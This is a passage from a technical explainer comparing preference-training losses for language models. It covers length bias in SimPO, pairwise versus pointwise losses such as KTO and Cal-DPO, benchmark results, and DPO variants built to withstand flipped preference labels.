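Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the length of held-out answers and their average log-probability under each trained model. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The supervised model's correlation was similar to SimPO's, so normalisation avoided adding a length bias but did not remove the existing one. An average can favour longer answers because adding predictable text raises it. For example, adding 50 tokens with a log-probability of −0.5 each to the worked pair's chosen answer would raise its average from −1.18 to −0.95, even if those tokens were padding.

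Length-normalised training can also make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on the Helpful and Harmless data, its answers averaged under 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. One entire reply was "Sure!", where the preferred answer offered to send links. On Reddit posts, SimPO's summaries averaged 32 tokens and some were ungrammatical. The cause is uncertain because SimPO also drops the reference model, and settings that suit a modern 8-billion-parameter model may not suit Pythia. But dividing by length evidently doesn't stop a model drifting to extreme lengths.

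GPT-4's judgements reflected the problem on only one of the two datasets. It preferred SimPO's summaries to the supervised model's only 33% of the time, but it preferred SimPO's dialogue replies 79% of the time, more often than DPO's (74%). It rewarded those replies even though they were too short and GPT-4 usually favours longer answers.

### How far to trust length-controlled win rates

Length control can reverse a ranking for good reason. Meng and colleagues' CPO version of Mistral Instruct wrote answers averaging 3,245 characters and had a higher raw win rate than the DPO version, 28.8% to 24.9%. With length control, its win rate was lower, 23.8% to 26.8%. CPO also scored higher than both DPO and SimPO on Arena-Hard, which Meng and colleagues ran without length control.

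The length correction can also create a lead. Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama 3 Instruct experiment using a stronger reward model to choose the pairs. DPO and SimPO then had the same raw win rate, 47.5, but SimPO's answers were 11% shorter, and with length control it led by 53.7 to 48.2. The whole 5.5-point lead therefore depends on how the regression adjusts for length. In the test by Dubois and colleagues, one model's corrected score still varied by nearly 10 points depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. Some of that variation may reflect real changes in quality, but a lead that appears only after the correction needs support from another measure. On Arena-Hard, SimPO's lead in Meng and colleagues' experiment was 1.3 points, well within the margin of error.

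Human votes provide such a check for SimPO's strongest model, a version of Gemma 2 9B. Training raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 51.1 to 72.4, far above the 55.0 of an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, it rose from 36th place to 25th in September 2024. Voters therefore also rated the trained model higher, but not near the top, where its AlpacaEval score would suggest it belonged.

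## Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference term of ORPO score answers differently, but all four are pairwise losses, meaning they depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss pushes each answer's score up or down separately, so it can also learn from single answers labelled good or bad. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairwise and four pointwise losses on data with complete pairs.

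### What changes when the gap disappears

Write s_w and s_l for the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The two kinds of loss then have the forms

Pairwise:  φ(s_w − s_l)

Pointwise:  ψ₊(s_w) + ψ₋(s_l)

Adding the same number to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, so the term β · log Z(x) cancels out in DPO.

A pointwise loss scores each answer alone, so it needs a threshold that separates good scores from bad ones. The simplest choice is a log-ratio of zero, where the answer is as likely as it was under the reference. But the optimal RLHF policy raises an answer's probability only if its reward exceeds β · log Z(x), a kind of average reward for the reference policy's own answers. If both answers in a pair fall below that average, the optimal policy makes both less likely, while a pointwise loss centred on zero still pushes the chosen answer's probability up.

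With r_w and r_l for the two log-ratios, three of the pointwise losses are

Cal-DPO:  −log σ(r_w − r_l) + ( r_w − 1/(2β) )² + ( r_l + 1/(2β) )²

NCA:  −log σ(βr_w) − ½ · log σ(−βr_w) − ½ · log σ(−βr_l)

APO-Zero:  −σ(βr_w) + σ(βr_l)

Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) pulls the chosen answer's log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the rejected one's towards −1/(2β). Its first term is pairwise, so the loss mixes pairwise and pointwise terms, although Gorbatovski and colleagues class it as pointwise. Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) has two terms that push the chosen answer's log-ratio in opposite directions. They balance when that log-ratio, r_w, equals (log 2)/β, or about 6.9 at β = 0.1, but the loss doesn't limit how far the rejected answer's log-ratio can fall. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO-Zero) uses the logistic function itself, which flattens at both ends.

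The table shows these losses at β = 0.1 for three pairs of log-ratios: the start of training, the worked pair, and a case where both answers have become much less likely.

| Loss | 0 and 0 | +2 and −1 | −10 and −13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| Cal-DPO | 50.7 | 25.0 | 289.0 |
| NCA | 1.386 | 1.319 | 1.590 |
| APO-Zero | 0 | −0.075 | −0.055 |

DPO's loss is the same in the last two columns, but in the last column the Cal-DPO and NCA losses are higher than before training. APO-Zero's loss is still lower than before training, though by a smaller amount. A pointwise loss therefore doesn't necessarily penalise a fall in the chosen answer's probability strongly enough to prevent it.

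Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) uses no reference policy. It takes ORPO's score, the log-odds of the geometric-mean token probability p, and its preference term simplifies to

ASFT:  −log p(y_w) − log( 1 − p(y_l) )

ASFT's preference term is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with the chosen answer as a positive example and the rejected one as a negative. On the worked pair, it equals 1.18 + 0.35 = 1.53, compared with 0.665 for ORPO's preference term. ASFT's term is never smaller than ORPO's when the two probabilities sum to at most 1. The original form of ASFT also adds a supervised term, as ORPO does.

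### KTO and single labelled answers

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) is the best-known method for answers that don't come in pairs. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues based the method on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people value uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, each further gain or loss matters less, and losses matter more than equal gains. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with money, the median person weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

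KTO applies this to the log-ratio r of a single answer. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, gives the loss as

L_KTO = w · ( 1 − σ( β · (r − KL) ) )  for a good answer

L_KTO = w · ( 1 − σ( β · (KL − r) ) )  for a bad answer

The reference point KL is the estimated divergence of the policy from the reference policy, and w is a weight for each class. If the divergence is 1 nat and both weights are 1, the worked pair's chosen answer contributes 1 − σ(0.1) ≈ 0.475 and its rejected answer contributes 1 − σ(0.2) ≈ 0.450. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original theory's power function with the logistic function because the exponent made training numerically unstable.

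This curve is steepest where r equals the reference point and flattens on both sides. KTO therefore gives little weight to answers that the policy already scores correctly by a wide margin or scores badly wrong, whereas DPO gives nearly full weight to the badly wrong ones. With equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero, the sum of KTO's two terms is APO-Zero's loss plus 1. Hugging Face offers that version for unpaired data and recommends it when the good answers are better than what the model would normally write, which is when zero is a sensible dividing line.

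The KTO trainer estimates the reference point by matching each prompt with an answer to a different prompt in the same batch, so a batch must contain more than one example. Hugging Face recommends at least four per step, since accumulating many tiny batches doesn't repair a poor estimate. When one label is rarer, developers should raise its weight until the weighted ratio of good to bad answers is between 1:1 and 4:3. With 10,000 good answers and 1,000 bad ones, the bad ones would need a weight between 7.5 and 10.

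Another method for single labels, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), keeps the log-ratio but uses a different reference point. As *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes it, BCO sets the reference point δ to the average implied reward of good and bad answers in the batch. The loss is −log σ(r̂ − δ) for good answers and −log σ(δ − r̂) for bad ones, where r̂ is the implied reward, or scaled log-ratio. Unlike KTO's loss, it stays steep when the policy is badly wrong. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a theoretical result that binary labels are enough for BCO to recover DPO's ordering of answers.

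### When unpaired labels are the better choice

A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down normally sees one answer, so the log contains no pairs. A developer could pay annotators to write or rank second answers, but a pointwise loss can use the log as it is. This kind of loss can also use very unequal numbers of good and bad answers. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, uses KTO and cites its robustness to such imbalance.

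Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they made its training data by splitting DPO's pairs into single answers. KTO still matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the good examples. When the pretrained model was good enough, KTO also worked without a supervised stage, whereas DPO always did best with one.

They had already seen signs that simple labels might be enough. They had tested an offline version of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, replacing its learned rewards with +1 for chosen answers and −1 for rejected ones. It matched DPO on every model except Llama 30B. However, preference training in that experiment barely improved on SFT for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so equal scores at those sizes are weak evidence that the losses work equally well.

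Neither KTO nor DPO was consistently better in a newer comparison. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences over Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles. When the supervised stage also used only Reddit data, KTO's win rate against human-written summaries was 51.1% and DPO's was 38.3%. When the supervised stage included news summaries too, DPO's win rate was higher, at 68.5% compared with 55.4% for KTO.

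If the data consists of pairs, splitting them into separate good and bad examples discards information. A preference label records that one answer is better than another, not that the rejected answer is bad. If both answers to an easy prompt are excellent, one is still labeled bad, even though it may be better than many of the good examples elsewhere in the dataset.

### Eight losses in one pipeline

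Gorbatovski and colleagues asked how much the pairwise form matters when every loss uses the same pairs. They sorted eight losses by whether they are pairwise or pointwise and by the score they use. DPO, IPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero use the log-ratio, while ORPO and ASFT use log-odds. They treated SimPO as a log-ratio method with a uniform reference. KTO was not among the eight, although APO-Zero is closely related to it.

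Every model went through a supervised stage and then one epoch of preference training. The chat experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with about 208,000 UltraChat dialogues for the supervised stage and about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs for the preference stage. Other experiments trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts, and Qwen2.5 7B and 14B to solve mathematics problems. The preference stage for mathematics used about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions.

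ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, so the researchers added one that multiplies the log-odds. They then tried at least six values of β for each loss, in most cases with four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

### ORPO without its supervised term

The researchers removed the supervised term that lets ORPO and ASFT train in one stage, so that both methods would fit this pipeline. They tested the change on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both stages. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by Arena-Hard scores, before β was tuned.

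| Start of preference training | Supervised term | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kept | 14.8 / 8.4 | 14.5 / 7.5 |
| After SFT | Kept | 13.4 / 7.7 | 11.4 / 7.5 |
| After SFT | Removed | 24.1 / 15.3 | 16.4 / 10.6 |

DPO scored 23.4 and 17.5 in the same setting, so two-stage ORPO roughly matched it. The separate SFT stage helped only when the researchers removed the supervised term from the second stage's loss. ORPO's preference term already raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and after SFT the supervised term mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.

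The one-stage versions might have done better with other settings, since their best weight on the preference term was 1, the highest the researchers tried. The comparison also covers only chat benchmarks. When Meng and colleagues added a supervised term to SimPO, its chat win rate fell but its performance in mathematics improved.

Tuning β improved both methods further. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, where β = 1 worked poorly for ASFT, tuning raised the win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT, so a comparison without tuning would have greatly understated ASFT's performance.

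### The best β for each loss

These are the values that gave each loss its best result:

| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Chat, Mistral 7B | Math, Qwen 7B | Math, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
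| APO-Zero | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| NCA | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| ASFT | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For DPO on Llama 8B, the best β was 0.003, about a thirtieth of the common default of 0.1. At 0.003, a pair needs a gap of 333 nats, instead of 10, before its implied preference probability reaches 73%. Liu, Liu and Cohan also found that a β below the default, 0.01, was best for a Mistral model. However, the default was best for DPO on mathematics with Qwen 7B, so a small β isn't right for every task.

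The best values found for Cal-DPO and SimPO differ by a factor of more than 3,000, even on the same model and data. Some of the best values, including SimPO's 20 and Cal-DPO's 0.00001 on Qwen 14B, are at the edge of the tested range, so even this sweep may have missed better values.

### Results by setting

Each loss in the table uses its best settings. The summarisation column gives the share of 500 comparisons in which the model's summary beat a reference summary. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and mathematics scores are average accuracy on six benchmarks.

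| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Math, Qwen 7B | Math, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
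| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On Reddit summaries, models trained with seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so only ASFT's lower score stands out. Win rates this high also leave little room for a better loss to improve on them. The 3-billion-parameter chat models also have similar scores on AlpacaEval 2.

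On Llama 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. The pairwise losses scored 19.0 to 21.5 on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise ones scored 13.5 to 17.3. On AlpacaEval 2, the pairwise average was 5.1 points higher. Every pairwise loss also comes out ahead when each loss is scored by the average of its three best runs, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run per loss. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks.

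The mathematics results don't depend on a judge model. At 7 billion parameters the groups overlap, with two pointwise losses, Cal-DPO and ASFT, scoring higher than the pairwise SimPO. At 14 billion every pairwise loss has a higher average than every pointwise one, though SimPO leads Cal-DPO by only half a point. The gap is clearest on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the pairwise losses solved 54.2% to 55.0% and the pointwise ones 50.3% to 51.2%. On the easier GSM8K, Cal-DPO had the highest score.

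The amount of supervised data also affects the comparison. The researchers repeated the Llama 8B experiment with SFT models trained on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat. Pairwise losses generally scored higher than pointwise ones when the share exceeded 5%. At 3%, ASFT beat the other pointwise losses and also beat ORPO and SimPO. All eight losses reached at least 95% of their full-data score with roughly a tenth of the dialogues.

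### The average score for a prompt

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap using the average score of a prompt's answers, which they call the prompt bias. A pairwise loss has equal and opposite slopes with respect to the two scores. In the worked pair, DPO's slopes are −0.043 for the chosen answer and +0.043 for the rejected one. The loss therefore does not push both scores up or down together, although their average may still move as a side effect of other updates.

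The slopes of a pointwise loss need not cancel. On the worked pair, Cal-DPO's squared terms at β = 0.1 have slopes of −6 and +8, which sum to +2, so lowering both scores by the same small amount would reduce the loss without changing the gap. The researchers argue that a model uses capacity on such shifts that it could have used to rank difficult pairs correctly. They say it has enough capacity for both on easy tasks and too little to shift the averages much on very hard ones, so they expect pointwise and pairwise losses to perform differently only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

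Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse a related problem mathematically in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They fit reward models to numerical ratings that contain an unknown offset for each prompt, for example because some prompts attract higher ratings whatever the answer. Subtracting the ratings of two answers to the same prompt removes the offset. If the model can't represent the offset, fitting each rating separately can leave an error that more data will not remove.

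Subtraction can also make estimates noisier in linear models when answers to the same prompt have similar features, because little signal remains in the difference. Lee and colleagues therefore find that neither approach is always better, and the earlier experiments they cite also had mixed results. Their theory supports the idea that prompt offsets can favour pairwise training, but it concerns reward models, not losses that train a policy directly.

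Gorbatovski and colleagues tested their account with a toy experiment. Each example had a number x as its prompt and two numbers as answers, and the higher answer was nearly always preferred. In one condition they added 0.9 to both answers whenever x was below 0.5, which created a prompt bias without changing which answer was higher. They trained small networks with one to eight hidden units on each loss and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

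All the losses reached the same accuracy without the added bias. When the bias was added, pointwise losses removed more of it from the network's scores. They ranked pairs less accurately at three hidden units, but the difference was unclear at one unit and disappeared above four. The experiment supports the claim that a pointwise loss can reduce ranking accuracy in shifting averages when capacity is limited.

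The toy experiment is weaker evidence about language models. The network receives each answer's quality as an input, so a single hidden unit that passed this number through would rank every pair correctly. The full explanation requires some pairs that are difficult to rank, and the toy has none. On real data, the scores of pairwise-trained Llama 8B models did vary more between prompts, as the account predicts, but the 3-billion-parameter results were mixed. The researchers also have no independent measure of whether a task is moderately difficult for a model, and they classify each setting after seeing whether the losses differ.

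The tuned values of β raise another difficulty for the explanation. At the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, the slopes of NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO cancel as DPO's do. With a very small β, they stay close to cancelling for a long time. At Cal-DPO's best β on Llama 8B, 0.0003, its targets are about ±1,667 nats, and the slopes for the worked pair are roughly −3,329 and +3,331. For the imbalance to reach a tenth of either slope, the two log-ratios would have to add up to about 167 nats in either direction. Long answers can produce a sum that large, but the explanation depends on this happening. ASFT avoids the problem because its log-odds are not measured from a reference. At its best β of 0.1, the imbalance on the worked pair is about 8% from the start. ASFT was also the weakest loss on Llama 8B.

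### How far the comparison supports the pairwise form

The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the pairwise losses' lead could be due to chance. Eight losses can be split into two labelled groups of four in 70 ways, and the p-value is the share of those splits in which the first group leads by at least as much as the pairwise losses did. On Llama 8B, the p-value was 0.014 for Arena-Hard, for MT-Bench (a test of multi-turn conversation), and for AlpacaEval 2 both with and without length control.

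That value is 1/70, the smallest this test can produce. It means the pairwise group's lead was the largest of all possible splits, but a lead ten times as large would have given the same value. The four results aren't independent confirmations, because they come from the same eight losses. The 3-billion-parameter chat models also show some separation between the groups, but it depends on the benchmark. The test gave 0.014 for Arena-Hard and the raw AlpacaEval win rate, 0.057 for the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, and 0.443 for MT-Bench.

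Eight losses are also a small and varied sample, and most of them differ in more than whether they use the gap between the two answers' scores. NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO each have a loss curve that no pairwise loss in the study shares. ORPO and ASFT are the closest match, since both use the same log-odds and length normalisation, with an added β. With Llama 8B, ORPO led ASFT by 7.4 points on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which is the strongest chat evidence for the pairwise form.

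The researchers made two more matched comparisons on mathematics, using scores from two other published methods, AlphaPO and a forward-KL version of DPO. They put each method's score into both a pairwise and a pointwise logistic loss. With Qwen 14B, the pairwise version led by 2.4 points for AlphaPO and 0.9 for forward KL. With Qwen 7B, it led by only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

These tests also show that the score doesn't always matter less than the pairwise form. On Qwen 14B, the pairwise forward-KL loss averaged 28.4, below all four of the original pointwise losses and 4.4 points below DPO. Choosing log-ratios or log-odds made little difference in this study, but a poor score can hurt performance more than a pointwise form does.

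Length normalisation complicates the same claim. The researchers kept each method's original choice, so SimPO, ORPO and ASFT divide by length and the other five don't. Those three are also the only ones without a reference policy, so the study can't separate the two effects. On Arena-Hard with Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3, IPO 15.9 and Cal-DPO 12.7, so the gap between the two pairwise methods, SimPO and IPO, is twice IPO's lead over Cal-DPO. But normalisation can't explain the overall gap between the groups, since ASFT also uses it and came last on Llama 8B.

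Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the gap either. On Llama 8B, the stated ranges give 112 combinations of β and learning rate for the pointwise losses and 67 for the pairwise ones, so the pointwise losses had the larger search. The range of learning rates is a more serious limitation, because NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate tried, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest. A wider range might improve either group and change the size of the gap.

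## Wrong labels in the preference data

Every loss described so far treats the recorded order of a pair as correct. If someone has swapped the two answers by mistake, DPO raises the worse answer's probability relative to the better one's. DPO also gives extra weight to pairs that contradict the policy, which can increase the damage.

### Mistakes, biases, disagreements and attacks

A label can be misleading for several reasons. Annotators sometimes misread an answer or guess, which swaps labels more or less at random. They can also share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, and repeat the same mistake. An attacker can deliberately swap the labels on the pairs where this does the most damage. Two annotators may also want different things, in which case neither label is wrong. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues treat such disagreement separately from noise, because a model trained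 on pooled labels tends to fit the majority's preferences at the expense of everyone else's. One remedy they describe, MinMax-DPO, chooses the policy that minimises the largest regret of any group.

Random mistakes do less harm than a shared bias of the same size. Suppose 70% of people prefer the shorter of two answers. If annotators guess at random on 40% of comparisons, half of those guesses are wrong, so the flip rate is 20% and 62% of the labels still favour the shorter answer. If they always pick the longer answer on those comparisons instead, only 42% of the labels favour the shorter one. Random flips only weaken a preference while the flip rate is below 50%, but a shared bias can reverse it, and collecting more labels from the same annotators doesn't correct this.

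Agreement between annotators shows how common conflicting labels are, but not what causes them. When Rafailov and colleagues had human raters compare summaries, the raters agreed with one another 65% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each label would match the majority view about 77% of the time. This would happen if everyone had the same preferences but mislabeled 23% of pairs, or if preferences were split 77 to 23 on each pair and nobody made a mistake.

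### Conservative DPO

Write u for the scaled gap, βh, and L(u) = −log σ(u) for the DPO loss. If each label has a probability ε of being wrong, the probability of the recorded order is

(1 − ε) · σ(u) + ε · σ(−u)

The exact maximum-likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of this sum. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, takes the logarithm of each term separately:

L_cons = (1 − ε) · L(u) + ε · L(−u)

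*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives it this way from Jensen's inequality, which guarantees that it is never smaller than the exact loss. It is also a form of label smoothing, an older technique for classifiers that replaces a target of 1 with 1 − ε.

For the worked pair, u is 0.3. With ε = 0.2, the conservative loss is 0.8 · 0.554 + 0.2 · 0.854 ≈ 0.614, and the exact loss is about 0.608. Because L(−u) = L(u) + u, the conservative loss simplifies to

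L_cons = L(u) + ε · u

The added term penalises a wide gap. The loss is smallest where σ(−u) = ε, which gives u = log((1 − ε)/ε), or log 4 ≈ 1.39 in this example. At β = 0.1, that is a gap of about 14 nats. If the gap grows past this point, training narrows it, as IPO does beyond its target. This limits the damage a swapped label can do, but it also limits the effect of a correct one.

### Robust DPO

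Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that equals the clean DPO loss on average, even when some labels are wrong. One way to find it is to try a combination a · L(u) + b · L(−u). A swapped label exchanges u and −u, so the average over flips equals L(u) if

(1 − ε) · a + ε · b = 1 and (1 − ε) · b + ε · a = 0

Solving these equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε). The robust DPO loss is therefore

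L_rob = ( (1 − ε) · L(u) − ε · L(−u) ) / (1 − 2ε) = L(u) − ε · u / (1 − 2ε)

On the worked pair, this loss is (0.443 − 0.171)/0.6 ≈ 0.454. If the label were swapped, it would be 0.954. The weighted average is 0.8 · 0.454 + 0.2 · 0.954 ≈ 0.554, the same as the clean DPO loss.

The two methods thus correct DPO in opposite directions. The conservative loss adds 0.06 to restrain the gap in case this label is wrong. The robust loss subtracts 0.1 to make up for the pull of wrong labels elsewhere in the data. The gradient weights show the same contrast:

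| Loss (ε = 0.2) | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if it is swapped | Average push in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.226 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.226 | 0.374 | 0.106 |
| Robust DPO | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.426 |

On average, robust DPO updates the model as DPO would with perfect labels, but on each pair with swapped labels, it moves the model further in the wrong direction than either alternative does.

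The corrected loss gives each pair DPO's weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), so at ε = 0.2 the weight never falls below 0.33. The loss on a single pair has no lower bound. At the same ε, it is −0.95 at a scaled gap of 3 and about −10 at a gap of 30. A model that can memorise individual pairs could keep lowering this loss by widening the gap on every pair, including those with wrong labels. The correction works only if correct and swapped labels affect the same parameters, so that their errors cancel.

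Suppose instead that many annotators label one pair, that 95% of people prefer the first answer, and that 20% of labels flip. The recorded share preferring the first answer is then 77%. The average DPO loss is smallest at a scaled gap of 1.21, compared with 2.94 for clean labels. Conservative DPO lowers this gap further, to 0.67, because it allows for flips that have already reduced the recorded share. Robust DPO restores the gap to 2.94. Conservative DPO is therefore better understood as a way to limit memorisation of individual labels than as a correction for flips.

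The exact maximum-likelihood loss is also smallest at 2.94 in this example. Chowdhury and colleagues criticise it as biased because its average also differs from the clean DPO loss, but a different average doesn't imply a different solution. The loss stays above −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22 on every pair and flattens out when the policy strongly contradicts a label, but it has the drawback of not being convex.

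They also note that their correction works for other losses. For IPO, the correction only changes the target from 1/(2β) to 1/(2β(1 − 2ε)), which has the same effect as a smaller β, so a developer who already tunes β gains nothing from it.

### Choosing the flip rate

Robust DPO can't recover the information lost when labels are flipped, so it needs more data as the flip rate ε rises. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that its estimation error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), which means it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data to match the accuracy it would reach with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The proof assumes that flips are random and that the supervised model covers the relevant kinds of answer. It applies most directly to log-linear policies, whose answer scores are weighted sums of fixed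 features. For neural networks, part of the error bound doesn't shrink with more data.

The theory also assumes that ε is known, and setting it too high is riskier than setting it too low. If 95% of people prefer the first answer and the true flip rate is 10%, then 86% of the labels favour it. With ε = 0.1, the average robust loss is smallest at the correct scaled gap of 2.94. With ε = 0.05, the best gap is 2.20, which is still closer to the correct value than DPO's 1.82. With ε = 0.2, the average loss has no minimum, and training can widen the gap indefinitely.

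Developers can't determine the flip rate ε from a pair's labels alone, because the same split can come from flipped labels or from real disagreement. They need other evidence, such as a sample relabelled by experts. Without it, they can tune ε as a setting, as Chowdhury and colleagues do in practice.

### Weighting pairs by their loss

Dr. DPO needs no flip rate. It reduces the influence of pairs with a high loss, on the assumption that their labels are more likely to be wrong. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give its formula as

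L_Dr = −β′ · log( average of exp(−ℓ/β′) )

where ℓ is the DPO loss of each pair and β′ is a separate setting from DPO's β. The gradient of each pair gets an extra weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′). With β′ = 1, this is σ(u), the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the recorded label. As β′ grows, the weights become equal and the method approaches DPO.

Multiplying DPO's weight by this factor, σ(u), changes which pairs matter most. At scaled gaps of −3, 0 and 3, DPO's weights of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05 become 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05, before a common rescaling. Pairs whose labels the policy strongly contradicts now count as little as pairs it has already learned, much as in KTO.

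Dr. DPO takes its name from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well under the worst plausible reweighting of its data. That normally means giving high-loss examples more weight. Yang and colleagues point out that Dr. DPO gives them less, because it applies the method's exponential formula to the log-likelihood instead of the loss. KLDPO, from the same family, does give high-loss pairs more weight. It is meant for cases where the population whose preferences matter changes, and with wrong labels it would tend to give more weight to the mislabelled pairs.

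Yang and colleagues warn that a high loss can come from a correct but difficult comparison as well as from a wrong label, so down-weighting may remove the pairs from which a model has most to learn. The problem is worse when the labels are biased. In the earlier example, where 58% of the labels favour the longer answer because of the annotators' bias, a policy that learns the majority view will give the correct 42% the higher loss. Dr. DPO would then reduce their weight and reinforce the bias. Dr. DPO is better suited to scattered errors, if the policy learns the general pattern before it memorises the exceptions.

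Other methods correct the data before training. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe PerpCorrect, which trains a small proxy model to help find and correct swapped labels. It identifies them by differences in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. PerpCorrect doesn't require changing the preference loss.

### Flipped labels on IMDb reviews

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on completing film reviews with positive sentiment. A GPT-2 Large model, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, generated several continuations of each opening. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and the researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 pairs, flipping each label with 40% probability, and used the same classifier to score the results.

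| Loss | Mean reward, 400 steps | Mean reward, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Hinge loss (SLiC) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Robust DPO matched training on clean labels, but the test suited it well because labels were flipped at random, as its derivation assumes. The task was also easy, since DPO with clean labels had already reached 0.99, near the maximum, after 200 steps. In theory, a 40% flip rate should require 25 times as much data, so full recovery from 10,000 pairs suggests that this task needed very few pairs when the labels were clean.

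Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO at the end of training. This isn't surprising at such a high flip rate, because with ε = 0.4 its loss is smallest at a scaled gap of only 0.41. The same smoothing did help when the researchers used it to train a separate reward model for reinforcement learning, raising the final reward from 0.78 to 0.87. The robust correction raised it to 0.94.

### Dialogue without added flips

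Chowdhury and colleagues also used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, but without flipping any labels. The data's true error rate is unknown, so they tried four values of ε and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. They then trained conservative DPO with the same ε. The table shows the percentage improvement over the supervised model's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers.

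| Loss | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| Conservative DPO | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| Robust DPO | 24.3 | 51.2 |

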